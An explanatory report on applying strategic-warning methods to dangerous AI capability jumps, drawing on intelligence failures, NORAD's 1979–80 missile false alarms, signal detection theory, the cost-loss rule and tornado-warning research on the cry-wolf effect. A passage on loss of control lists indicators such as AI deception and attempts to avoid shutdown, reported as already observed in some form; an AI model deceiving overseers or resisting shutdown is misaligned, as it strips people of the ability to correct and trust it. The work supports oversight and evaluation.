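# Warning of dangerous jumps in AI capability when the signals are ambiguous and keep recurring

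## What is strategic warning, and what would it warn of in AI?

Strategic warning means alerting decision-makers to a possible major threat early enough for them to prepare for it or prevent it. American intelligence agencies made it a specialty in the late 1940s, when they feared a surprise attack by the Soviet Union or its allies. Researchers have since begun to apply its methods to artificial intelligence (AI), to warn of systems with dangerous abilities that nobody has prepared for.

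The Korean War is a well-documented case of ambiguous warning signals. On 3 October 1950 Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would send in troops if American and United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. The forces kept moving north. From about 26 October they were in contact with Chinese soldiers, took prisoners and identified units. Each sign had a milder explanation. The threat could have been a bluff, and some prisoners did not prove that a whole army had entered Korea. When President Truman met General MacArthur, the commander in Korea, on 15 October, both thought Chinese intervention unlikely. A month later an interagency intelligence committee judged a major intervention likely, though it could have said so more forcefully. Nobody halted the advance or prepared a defence, and on 26 November the Chinese launched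 a massive offensive. In *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook she first wrote in the early 1970s as a government warning analyst, Grabo (2002) argues that the intelligence was substantial but the warning failed because no one acted on it.

*The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) reviews decades of American manuals and scholarship and finds that their definitions of "warning" often contradict one another. This report uses a definition close to the one in Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987), which counts any judgement as strategic if it comes early enough to allow countermeasures. Tactical warning comes when an attack is under way, or so close that the attacker cannot call the forces back. An analyst can give strategic warning months ahead without knowing the date of the attack. In AI, an alert that someone is using a model to break into a hospital network would be tactical. A judgement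 in spring that the models due next winter will let unskilled people do the same would be strategic.

Warning differs from forecasting, which involves stating how probable an event is and is done well if the probabilities hold up over many cases. A warner has to make sure that a particular danger registers with a particular person who has the authority to act. Proctor reports that warning specialists often describe their work as attending to what is possible over what is most probable. Taken literally, this goes too far, since a list of everything possible would help nobody, and Grabo insists that a warning is itself an assessment of probabilities. The two views are compatible because the decision to warn depends on how severe a danger is as well as how probable it is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a think-tank proposal to apply warning methods to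 AI, argues that even a five percent chance of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat the matter as a priority. Someone who accepts that estimate expects the event not to happen but still has good reason to warn.

An incident report, by contrast, describes something that has already happened. It can contribute to a warning if the incident suggests that something worse is coming, but strategic warning of any damage has to come before that damage occurs.

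### The chain from indicator to response

Turning the first faint sign into useful action takes six steps: someone chooses what to look for, someone observes it, analysts judge what it means, they communicate the judgement, a decision-maker decides, and an organisation responds. CIA analysts cited by Proctor called this a "fragile chain" because a break at any step can make the whole effort fail.

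An indicator is something observable, chosen in advance, that would suggest the feared event is becoming more likely. An indication is an actual observation that matches an indicator. For example, if the indicator is "the adversary calls up its reservists", a report that reservists are arriving at their barracks is an indication. Analysts who have no list of indicators must decide after the fact what counts as alarming, and almost any odd event can then look sinister or harmless depending on their mood. By the criteria that Proctor collects, a good indicator is timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Uniqueness is hard to achieve because, for example, troops mass on a border for exercises as well as before an invasion.

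People can also choose indicators based on a wrong assumption. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that shocked policymakers in Washington. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, traces part of the shock to a belief that progress in AI always required more advanced chips, which American export controls kept from China. Chinese engineers wrote software that got more out of the chips they had. An analyst who tracked only chip shipments would have missed that improvement.

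Observers can miss a threat even when they have the means to detect it. Grabo holds that the United States could have avoided the disaster at Pearl Harbor in 1941 if it had fully used its available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese task force. Intelligence collectors look where someone has already told them a threat may lie, so a poor assessment of the threat leaves the next assessment short of facts.

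Judgement often fails because nobody combines the evidence. In 1962 one group of American analysts studied the Soviet Union and Berlin while another studied Latin America, and they worked largely apart until just before Soviet missiles were discovered in Cuba. Adding more people doesn't reliably solve the problem. Grabo found that large committees tend to weaken a judgement, and that a minority often held the most accurate view in a crisis. This is a practitioner's impression and should be treated with some caution, because dissenters who turn out to be wrong are easier to forget.

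Grabo holds that even a sound judgement is not a warning until the policymaker has received it and knows that he has been warned. Before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, several telling pieces of information apparently never reached senior officials, partly because so much else was arriving. Wording can also obscure a warning. A statement that the adversary can attack if he chooses may reassure a busy reader, even when most of the evidence suggests that he has already chosen to. Some analysts hold back altogether. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid, lists fear of crying wolf among the barriers to early warning, along with fear of being wrong, of upsetting the group and of annoying superiors.

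Decision-makers may receive a clear warning and not believe it. American officials warned persistently that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), the French and German governments remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the American intelligence failure over Iraq. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland. Finally, a decision can come too late for any response to help. The last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of the attack, when it may have been too late for effective military action.

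So "the warning failed" is a poor diagnosis unless it specifies which stage failed. Ikani proposes grading the analysis, the communication and the political reception separately, each on a scale from full success to complete failure. In AI, better tests of models would strengthen the analysis but leave the communication and political reception as weak as before.

### What the feared event could be

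Four kinds of AI model cause most of the concern. The first could give a person without specialist training serious help with a biological weapon, guiding them past the steps that used to stop such people. The second could find and exploit software weaknesses with little human help, which would make skilled cyberattacks cheap to carry out. The third could automate AI research. It would not directly harm anyone, but its successors might arrive faster than anyone could test or regulate them. The fourth could act beyond its operators' control, which the Institute for Security and Technology defines as a state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results.

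These dangers don't fit the military scheme well. Grabo defines an indicator as a step that an adversary should or may take to prepare for hostilities. A company that trains a model is not preparing for hostilities, and the dangerous ability may be a by-product of useful ones, so watchers have no mobilisation to look for. Intelligence officers also tend to treat a threat as capability plus intent. With weapons and cyberattacks, the intent comes from people, who may have it years before any model can help them. The danger from faster AI research requires no hostile intent. For loss of control, the system's own behaviour takes the place of intent, which is why the Institute for Security and Technology lists indicators such as deception and attempts to avoid shutdown. It finds that researchers or users have already observed all seven of its indicators in some form, but it still calls loss of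 control hypothetical, so all the indicators can apparently be present without the event occurring.

Langan Riekhof and Lin define strategic technological surprises as technological developments that unexpectedly overturn core planning assumptions, alter a strategic domain and so require a major response. The surprise has to catch key decision-makers unprepared for the technology itself or for its timing, uses, spread or consequences. R1 met this definition even though most AI researchers had seen it coming, because they seldom talked with policymakers, who were caught unprepared. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that policymakers' reaction partly determines whether a surprise is strategic. This is a weakness in the definition, because it implies that a government could make a shock less strategic by ignoring it. A safer test is whether the development warrants a major response, even if it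 never gets one.

### Capability is not harm

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which developers have said they will apply stronger safeguards. A model can cross one without causing harm. For harm to follow, someone with bad intentions has to get access to the model, get past its safeguards and succeed in what they attempt, or the model itself has to act outside its limits in a setting where that does damage.

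Langan Riekhof and Lin note that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years ahead of American estimates. An analyst who had warned in 1948 that the bomb was a year away would have been right, even though the Soviet Union never used a nuclear weapon in war, because the warning concerned the bomb and not its use. People who warn of an AI capability should be judged the same way, by whether the model could do what they said. Harm also doesn't show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, since a skilled criminal might do great harm with a model that falls below every threshold.

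Researchers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. They give the model tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, such as breaking into a practice network built with known flaws or solving problems that arise in laboratory work. They then compare the model's scores with those of human experts or with a level set beforehand. The scores depend partly on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

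Because a response takes time, it makes sense to set an alert threshold, a lower test score that triggers an alert before the model reaches the capability threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that the alert threshold is 40 points, the capability threshold is 70, and scores rise by 5 points a month across successive models. The alert then gives six months' notice. If the developer needs four months to repeat the tests, persuade its leadership and install safeguards, it has two months to spare. Now suppose that the next model makes a capability jump, a gain clearly larger than the earlier trend predicted, and scores 65. At the old rate, only one month remains, so the safeguards will arrive three months late. If the model had scored 75, the same test would have triggered the alert and shown that the model had already passed the capability threshold.

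Waiting for certainty uses up time needed to prepare. Proctor describes a US Defense Department model in which the room for preventive decisions shrinks as a threat becomes more likely and less ambiguous. Wanting one more test before deciding is often reasonable, but the extra confidence comes with weeks less to prepare.

### Five ways a warning can turn out

Suppose that someone has issued a warning and that, some time later, others look back to see how it did.

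| Outcome | Was the event coming? | What an onlooker has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | Yes, and it arrived | The event |
| False | No | Nothing |
| Premature | Yes, but later than the warning implied | Nothing yet |
| Averted | Yes, until people acted on the warning | Nothing |
| Unresolved | The evidence does not settle it | Nothing conclusive |

Four of the five look much alike to an onlooker, who could easily call them all "false alarms". Experts gave numerous warnings of a global pandemic before COVID-19, and anyone who had scored those warnings in 2018 could have marked them false when they were only premature.

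An averted event is even harder to recognise, because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. Grabo notes that one can rarely prove good forecasting enabled a nation to avoid disaster, and that a non-event attracts no attention. Ikani cites a paradox from the older literature, that most successful warnings look like false alarms. If a developer withholds a model after a worrying test and no attack follows, critics can say the model was always harmless. Only evidence about the model itself, such as its performance with the safeguards switched off, could begin to answer them.

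A warning is unresolved when the observations cannot show whether the danger was real. The developer may have withdrawn the model before anyone measured it properly, or the test may have been too easy to show the full extent of the model's ability. Recording such a warning as false would imply that there was no danger, which nobody knows.

These categories also give a bad warner excuses for a failed prediction, such as that the event is merely late or that the warning prevented it. An effective defence is for the warner to state at the outset what event the warning concerns, by what date it should occur, and what observation would count against it. Without such a record, the count of false alarms depends heavily on who keeps it. If one of ten warnings is visibly borne out, four are false, two premature, one averted and two unresolved, a careful onlooker counts four false alarms, but a hurried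 one counts nine by including every warning that was not visibly borne out.

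## How many false alarms should a good warning system give?

Even an honest count of false alarms doesn't show whether a warning system is good. A watcher can avoid all false alarms by never raising the alarm, or avoid all misses by raising it every day. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, addresses this by separating the quality of the evidence from the watcher's readiness to raise the alarm.

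Suppose that one AI model release in 100 crosses a dangerous capability threshold. (All figures in this example are invented.) Evaluators give every release the same test. Models that have crossed the threshold usually score higher than models that haven't, but a harmless model may score high because it saw some of the answers during training, and a dangerous one may score low because the evaluators failed to draw out its full ability. On a graph, the scores of the two groups form overlapping humps. Researchers call the harmless models' hump noise and the dangerous models' hump signal.

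Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the humps in standard deviations. The criterion is the score at which the evaluators raise the alarm. Wherever they put it within the overlap, they will get some misses and some false alarms. Suppose that at one criterion the test detects 90% of crossings and wrongly flags 10% of the other releases. If both humps are bell-shaped and equally wide, d′ is about 2.6. The table shows the results for 1,000 releases, ten of which cross the threshold, if the evaluators keep the same test and move only the criterion.

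| Criterion | Crossings caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 harmless releases | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.9 | 10 | 37% |
| Middle | 9.0 | 99 | 8% |
| Low | 9.9 | 402 | 2% |

Moving from the middle criterion to the high one removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but quadruples the misses. Moving to the low one catches almost every crossing but adds some 300 false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. For a worthless test it is a straight diagonal, because the hit rate rises only as fast as the false-alarm rate. The better the test, the more the curve bows towards the corner where there are no misses and no false alarms. Choosing a criterion only selects a point on the curve, so to reduce both errors at once the evaluators need better evidence, such as evidence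 from more realistic tasks or more thorough elicitation.

### What a single alarm means

At the middle criterion, the test flags nine of the ten crossings and 99 of the 990 harmless releases. Of its 108 alarms, 99 are false, so the chance that an alarm signals a real crossing is about 8%.

Only 8% of alarms come from a crossing, a much lower figure than many people expect from a test that detects 90% of crossings. The figure follows from Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, the rule is that the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is if the danger is real than if it is not. Before the test, the odds of a crossing are 1 to 99. An alarm is nine times as probable after a crossing as without one (90% against 10%), so the odds become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. The alarm makes a crossing about eight times as probable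 as before, but crossings are so rare that most alarms are still false. Even if the test detected 99% of crossings and wrongly flagged only 1% of other cases, half of its alarms would be false at this base rate.

The phrase "false alarm rate" has two meanings. In signal detection theory, it means the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, which is 10% in the example. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004), a paper on weather warnings, uses it to mean the share of warnings that prove false, which is 92% in the example. A critic who quotes 92% and a developer who quotes 10% may therefore be describing the same test.

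### When an alarm justifies action

Whether 92% is too many depends on the cost of acting on an alarm, C, and the loss that acting avoids, L. Acting always costs C, while not acting leads to the loss L with probability p, or an average loss of pL. Acting is therefore worthwhile when p is greater than C/L, which is known as the cost-loss rule.

Roulston and Smith apply the cost-loss ratio (C/L) to Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, answering his cry costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. C/L is therefore 0.1, and the boy should call them even if he thinks the chance of a wolf is only 10%. Up to 90% of his cries could then be false without his being at fault, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

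In the running example, let L be 50 times C, so the rule is to act when the probability is above 2%. The 8% alarm is well above that threshold. Acting on 12 such alarms costs 12C and prevents, on average, one loss of 50C. The 1% base rate is too low to justify acting, because acting on 100 releases without testing them would cost 100C to prevent, on average, one loss of 50C.

Under this rule, the evaluators should lower the criterion until a release that only just sets off the alarm has a 2% chance of having crossed. The test then detects about 84% of crossings and wrongly flags about 6% of other releases. Actions and losses together total about 146C per 1,000 releases, against 158C at the middle criterion and 500C with no warning system. About seven in eight alarms are still false, which is the right share for these costs and this quality of evidence, because a system with a smaller share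 would miss too many crossings.

*The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* (Minson et al., 2019) found that users who can tolerate false alerts do best overall by asking for alerts at levels of shaking far below what causes damage. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* reports that, for a place that has two damaging earthquakes in a decade, a system with an excellent chance of catching both will probably also give four false warnings. That is worthwhile for a railway, which only has to slow its trains. A user with a more expensive precaution would want a higher threshold, so no single threshold is right for everyone who receives the same alert.

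### Weak remedies and tired audiences

In the rule, L is the loss that acting avoids, which may be much smaller than the total loss. If withholding a model prevents only half of the expected harm, because a rival releases a similar one or thieves copy it, L falls from 50C to 25C and the threshold for action rises from 2% to 4%. The 8% alarm still justifies action, but it would not if withholding the model prevented less than about a quarter of the harm.

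False alarms may also do harm later, if people respond less to the next one. If each false alarm does future damage worth F, acting is worthwhile only when p is greater than (C + F)/(L + F). The 8% alarm still justifies action if F is twice C, which raises the threshold to about 6%, but not if F is four times C, which raises it to about 9%. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this cry-wolf effect is in real people.

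Roulston and Smith built the effect into the rule by letting compliance depend on the probability threshold for issuing a warning. In their simplest version, acting costs very little, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, w. A higher threshold makes more people comply but leaves more events without a warning. The share of events in which people are warned and comply is w(1 − w²), which is greatest when w is about 58%. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, far above what the plain cost-loss rule would suggest for such destructive events.

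That result doesn't apply well to rare dangers. When Roulston and Smith assumed that confident forecasts were rare and that users were quite intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold to the best level cut expected costs by less than 5%. Such users respond only to near-certain warnings, which are very rare. In the running example, evaluators who waited for a 58% probability from the single test would catch only about one crossing in four. Roulston and Smith also concede that the link between warning thresholds and compliance is poorly understood, so their curves only illustrate the problem.

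They prefer that forecasters state probabilities and leave each user to decide. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier findings that numerical measures of risk improve people's decisions compared with a single best guess, though not by as much as they could. People can still misunderstand a stated probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities were wrong, although someone who says 5% expects to find no wolf nineteen times in twenty. Even if every figure behind the middle criterion were correct, ten alarms in a row from it would all be false about 42% of the time.

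### A second test

Suppose evaluators run a second test of the same quality on a flagged model, and it also gives an alarm. How much the second alarm adds depends on whether the two tests' errors are independent. If a harmless model that set off the first test is no more likely than any other harmless model to set off the second, the odds of a crossing multiply by nine again, from 1:11 to 9:11, and the probability rises to 45%. If the second test always repeats the first one's error, perhaps because both use questions whose answers leaked into the training data, the second alarm was bound to follow the first, so the probability stays at 8%. If half of the harmless models that set off the first test also set off the second, the probability rises to about 14%.

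An independent all-clear divides the odds by nine, which lowers the probability from 8% to the original 1%, below the threshold for action.

If the evaluators act only when both independent tests give an alarm, they catch 81% of crossings and wrongly flag 1% of other releases. The first test alone caught 59% when its criterion was strict enough to wrongly flag only 1%. Total costs fall from 146C to 113C per 1,000 releases, excluding the cost of the second test and the delay while it runs.

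### The missile alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) watched for Soviet missiles with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars, which detect the missile itself. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, but other sources of heat could look similar. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. The senators count only four cases in 1979 and 1980 that went to the next level, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. None was an attack, and no one ever called the final conference, which brings in the President.

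On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live display. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the same attack appeared at four command centres, so it didn't look like a local fault. But all four were showing the output of one computer, so together they counted as only one piece of evidence. The independent evidence came from the sensors. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a White House file containing Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter, reports that officers outside NORAD noticed anomalies within a minute because they also received data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had found none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles that the display showed on their way.

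Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. By then, fighters had taken off, and the President's airborne command post had left without him. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, but Wright writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft.

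Investigators traced the errors of June 1980 to a cheap integrated circuit in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages to the other command posts. Those messages normally carried zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty part replaced some zeros with 2s. Early on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Some minutes later the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, NORAD's own screen never showed the false data because its information came by another route. Again the satellites and radars showed nothing. The command posts were also receiving different numbers, in no order that a real attack would follow, which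 gave the officers a clue that the realistic simulation of 1979 had not.

Even with independent sensors, however, the alert on 3 June lasted 33 minutes. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a specialist blog, reconstructs the sequence and finds it hard to explain why officers went on to a threat assessment conference nine minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. Three days later, as NORAD tried to reproduce the fault, the false numbers came back and bomber crews started their engines again. This happened partly because the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. He could have compared NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, but his orders didn't require it. Hart and Goldwater report that his new instructions were to make that comparison first, under most conditions.

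The senators defended the decision to start the engines, and under the cost-loss rule their defence holds for 3 June. Starting the engines used few resources and was easy to reverse, and in a real attack the bombers would have had only minutes to escape. The defence is weaker for 6 June, when everyone knew that the equipment was producing false numbers. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms would not lead people to ignore a real one.

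Independent sources can also agree on a false alarm by coincidence. Wright notes that the 1979 alarm would have been far more serious if the radars had picked up unrelated missile launches at the time. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a Soviet exercise on 15 March 1980 in which the early path of one of four missiles suggested it might land in the United States. The circuit failed eleven weeks later. If both had happened on the same morning, the sensors would have appeared to confirm a display that was wrong.

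### When nobody agrees on the numbers

Missile-warning officers could learn from thousands of harmless detections, but evaluators of AI models have far fewer cases, and the event they fear may never have happened. A hundred releases without a crossing would be compatible with any base rate from zero to about 3%, and the rate among past releases may not hold for more capable ones. The detection rate is also hard to estimate, because measuring it requires models that are already known to have crossed.

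Rough numbers can still settle some arguments. With the test in the example and L at 50C, an alarm justifies action if the base rate is above about 1 in 440, and an all-clear justifies doing nothing if the base rate is below about 1 in 6. People whose estimates of the base rate differ but fall between those two figures should make the same decision once they have seen the result. Someone who estimates 1 in 1,000 would disagree with them about acting on an alarm, because at that base rate the chance of a crossing is below 1% even after an alarm.

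Disputes about L are harder to contain. The Institute for Security and Technology holds that a 5% chance of the worst case should make the matter a priority. This implies a loss (L) at least 20 times the cost of acting (C), a modest assumption for a catastrophe. But if someone sets L at a million times C, the rule requires acting on a one-in-a-million chance, and almost any imagined scenario will meet that threshold.

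L counts only the loss that a particular action avoids, so a month's delay by one developer might prevent very little of even a huge catastrophe. Acting can also do enormous harm. Starting a bomber's engines by mistake wastes fuel, but launching missiles by mistake starts the war that the warning system exists to prevent, which is why Wright argues that the United States should give up the option of launching on warning. Mistaken action on an AI warning would usually do less harm, though withholding a useful model for years could still do serious harm.

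It also helps to work out which test result would change the decision. If L is a million times C, no result would. Even after an all-clear from the test in the example, there is about a one in 900 chance that the model has crossed, and under the rule, a much smaller chance is enough to justify acting. Someone who would act whatever the test showed is proposing a permanent precaution, and has to justify taking it on every release, including those that set off no alarm.

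## Do repeated false alarms make people stop responding?

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect, the weakening of people's response after false alarms, in laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and then repeated it while recording signs of fear such as heart rate. The volunteers reacted less strongly to the renewed threat. A cancelled threat can evidently make the next one less frightening, but people who are less afraid may still act on a warning.

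In Bolton and Katok's main experiment, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss averaged 50% but changed from round to round. Three-quarters of the students saw a forecast each round, which gave the probability of a loss, a recommendation, or both. After allowing for practice, as wrong forecasts accumulated, students became less willing to follow a forecast that told them to depart from their usual choice. The estimates imply that each past error cut the odds of following such a forecast by about 5% when students could see the probability, and by about 9% when they saw only a recommendation. In the recommendation-only case, a student who would otherwise follow 62% of such forecasts would follow about 60% after one more error.

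The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false alarms, because Bolton and Katok counted every wrong forecast, including those that implied safety in a round when the loss occurred. In half of the groups, the precaution cost so little that students usually paid for it anyway, so they grew reluctant to follow the forecasts that implied they should skip it. The students lost confidence in a source that both gave false alarms and missed real losses.

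A loss of two percentage points per false alarm is small, but it could add up. In the earlier example of the AI test, where an alarm has an 8% chance of being right, acting on it is worth about 3.2C on average after subtracting C, the cost of acting. Suppose each false alarm makes people two points less likely to act on every later alarm. Over 20 later alarms, the loss comes to about 1.3C. It would have to reach about 3.5C, which would take about 55 later alarms, before the first alarm no longer justified action. A weak cry-wolf effect is therefore a poor reason to withhold a warning unless the warner expects to issue a great many more.

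### Tornado warnings

Most field research on this question is about tornado warnings in the United States. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area during the warning period, and about three in four warnings are false by this definition. The share of false alarms varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people fare worse where it is higher.

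Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that they do. Using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%, with other factors in the model held constant. The effect held for several ways of defining the area and the period. False alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about equal size. They concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

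Casualties are only indirect evidence of how people respond, because nobody observed whether the victims had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways the model left out, such as how easily residents can see a storm coming.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of one of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, most of which produced a tornado. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action. The estimates imply that where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. As far as the researchers knew, this was the first direct quantitative evidence of such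 a link, and they urged significant caution in interpreting it.

That caution is justified, partly because only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in those counties. A more serious problem is that everyone in a county shares one false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews provide only 17 data points on false alarms, and a few unusual counties could produce the result. The ratio also covered the year of the event being studied. In the two counties where the warning proved false, that warning raised the ratio, and residents who saw no tornado had less reason to shelter, regardless of past false alarms.

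*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such link. It used four online surveys, run in 2016, which asked 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states whether they had acted after a tornado alert, and it matched their answers to five years of county records. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted action. The estimates are precise enough to conflict with those of Trainor and colleagues, so the null result can't be explained just by the study being too small. Where the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of acting were between 3% lower and 15% higher in the first pair of surveys, and between 6% lower and 13% higher in the second (95% intervals).

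The findings may be compatible if the surveys covered places where false alarms had already made people lose interest. The average county false alarm ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. If people lose interest as the ratio climbs from 50% to 75%, comparing places at 80% with places at 100% would not detect it. The surveys also relied on memories of events possibly long past, whereas Trainor and colleagues called people within weeks.

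Trainor and colleagues report that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no cry-wolf effect. The field evidence as a whole makes a modest effect plausible but doesn't establish it. The casualty figures are the hardest evidence to dismiss because they don't depend on anyone's memory. None of these studies suggests that people stop responding altogether.

### Actual and perceived false-alarm rates

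People can only hold frequent false alarms against a forecaster if they have some idea how frequent they are. In surveys by Lim and colleagues, respondents estimated on average that 39% of warnings in their area were false alarms, less than half the true figure, and their estimates had essentially no correlation with the county records. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 ("never") to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of the counties were false alarms.

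No agency tells the public afterwards that a warning was false, so people judge from what they happen to see and hear. They also mean different things by "false alarm". About 41% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed described it as a reasonable prediction that didn't come true. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and 7% meant a siren test or a malfunction. A few said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

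In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in a large regional survey that people who thought the warning system inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take protective action in a hypothetical warning. Official records showed that perceptions of accuracy partly reflected real experience. Together, these findings suggest that actual errors lead people to perceive the system as inaccurate, then to distrust it, and finally not to act. But the link between distrust and inaction rests on what people say they would do, and the link between actual and perceived errors conflicts with the near-zero correlation that Lim and colleagues found.

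Studies disagree even on the direction of the effect of perceived false alarms. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 0.8% for each percentage-point increase in perceived false alarms. They note that an earlier study of undergraduates in Nebraska found the opposite. Responding to warnings may itself lead people to perceive more false alarms, since someone who takes shelter at every warning has more chances to notice that nothing came.

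Trainor and colleagues found that the actual false-alarm ratio predicted behaviour but the perceived ratio did not. People may learn from experience without keeping count, much as a driver slows at a bad junction without knowing its accident rate. Or the counties may differ in some way that nobody measured. The explanation matters for anyone who hopes to fix the problem with better publicity. If people believe that 39% of warnings are false and the truth is 87%, telling them the truth could make them less likely to respond.

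### People who work with alarms

Unlike the weather studies, research on automation distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent). One might expect false alarms to damage only compliance and misses only reliance.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested this with students who performed a tracking task while watching a simulated system for faults. Some had an automatic detector prone to false alarms, and others had one prone to misses. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did. They reduced both compliance (responding when the alarm sounds) and reliance (trusting the detector when it is silent), while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. A plausible reason is that false alarms are conspicuous, so a user who has seen several starts to doubt the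 detector even when it is silent. The user then checks for faults independently, which takes attention the detector was supposed to free up.

Laboratory findings about students don't always hold for professionals at work. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied records of alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that the neglected alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres were slower to respond. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

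The controllers could safely ignore an alert because they could judge each case from the radar display. A resident who hears a siren at night has little other information. Unanswered alarms are therefore weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect unless someone has checked whether the ignored alarms were true.

### Why responses might weaken

People may respond less to alarms for several reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that they have learned that most alarms are false, so they lower their estimate of the danger when the next one sounds. That is sound reasoning, but they can then go wrong by responding in proportion to the estimate, as people did in experiments cited by Lim and colleagues. Someone who did this with alarms that are right 8% of the time would act on about one in twelve, even if missing a real danger would do enough harm to justify acting on all of them. A clear account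 of the harm from missed dangers and needless responses might help such a person, and more accurate alarms certainly would.

Habituation means that people respond less to an alarm simply because it is repeated. It doesn't depend on whether they think the alarm is accurate, so it would weaken their response to accurate alarms too, and the remedy is to sound fewer alarms. Tornado warnings are a poor test of habituation. The counties in the surveys by Lim and colleagues averaged only about 13 warnings in five years, far fewer than a hospital monitor might give in a day.

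People may also resent having taken a precaution that proved unnecessary, though there is little sign of this with tornadoes. Respondents to the same surveys reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. But sheltering takes minutes and costs almost nothing. Resentment probably also depends on whether people think the forecaster had a good reason to warn. One person interviewed by Trainor and colleagues said of a false alarm, "they lied to us", while others said that forecasters aren't perfect. Forecasters can give people grounds for the more generous view by explaining afterwards what the evidence was and why it justified a warning at the time.

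Loss of trust differs from discounting because people come to doubt the source itself. If they conclude that an agency exaggerates, they may also ignore its warnings about other dangers, even when it has good evidence. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters also perceived fewer false alarms, but it is hard to tell which causes which. Trust may make people forgive errors, or noticing few errors may make it easier to trust.

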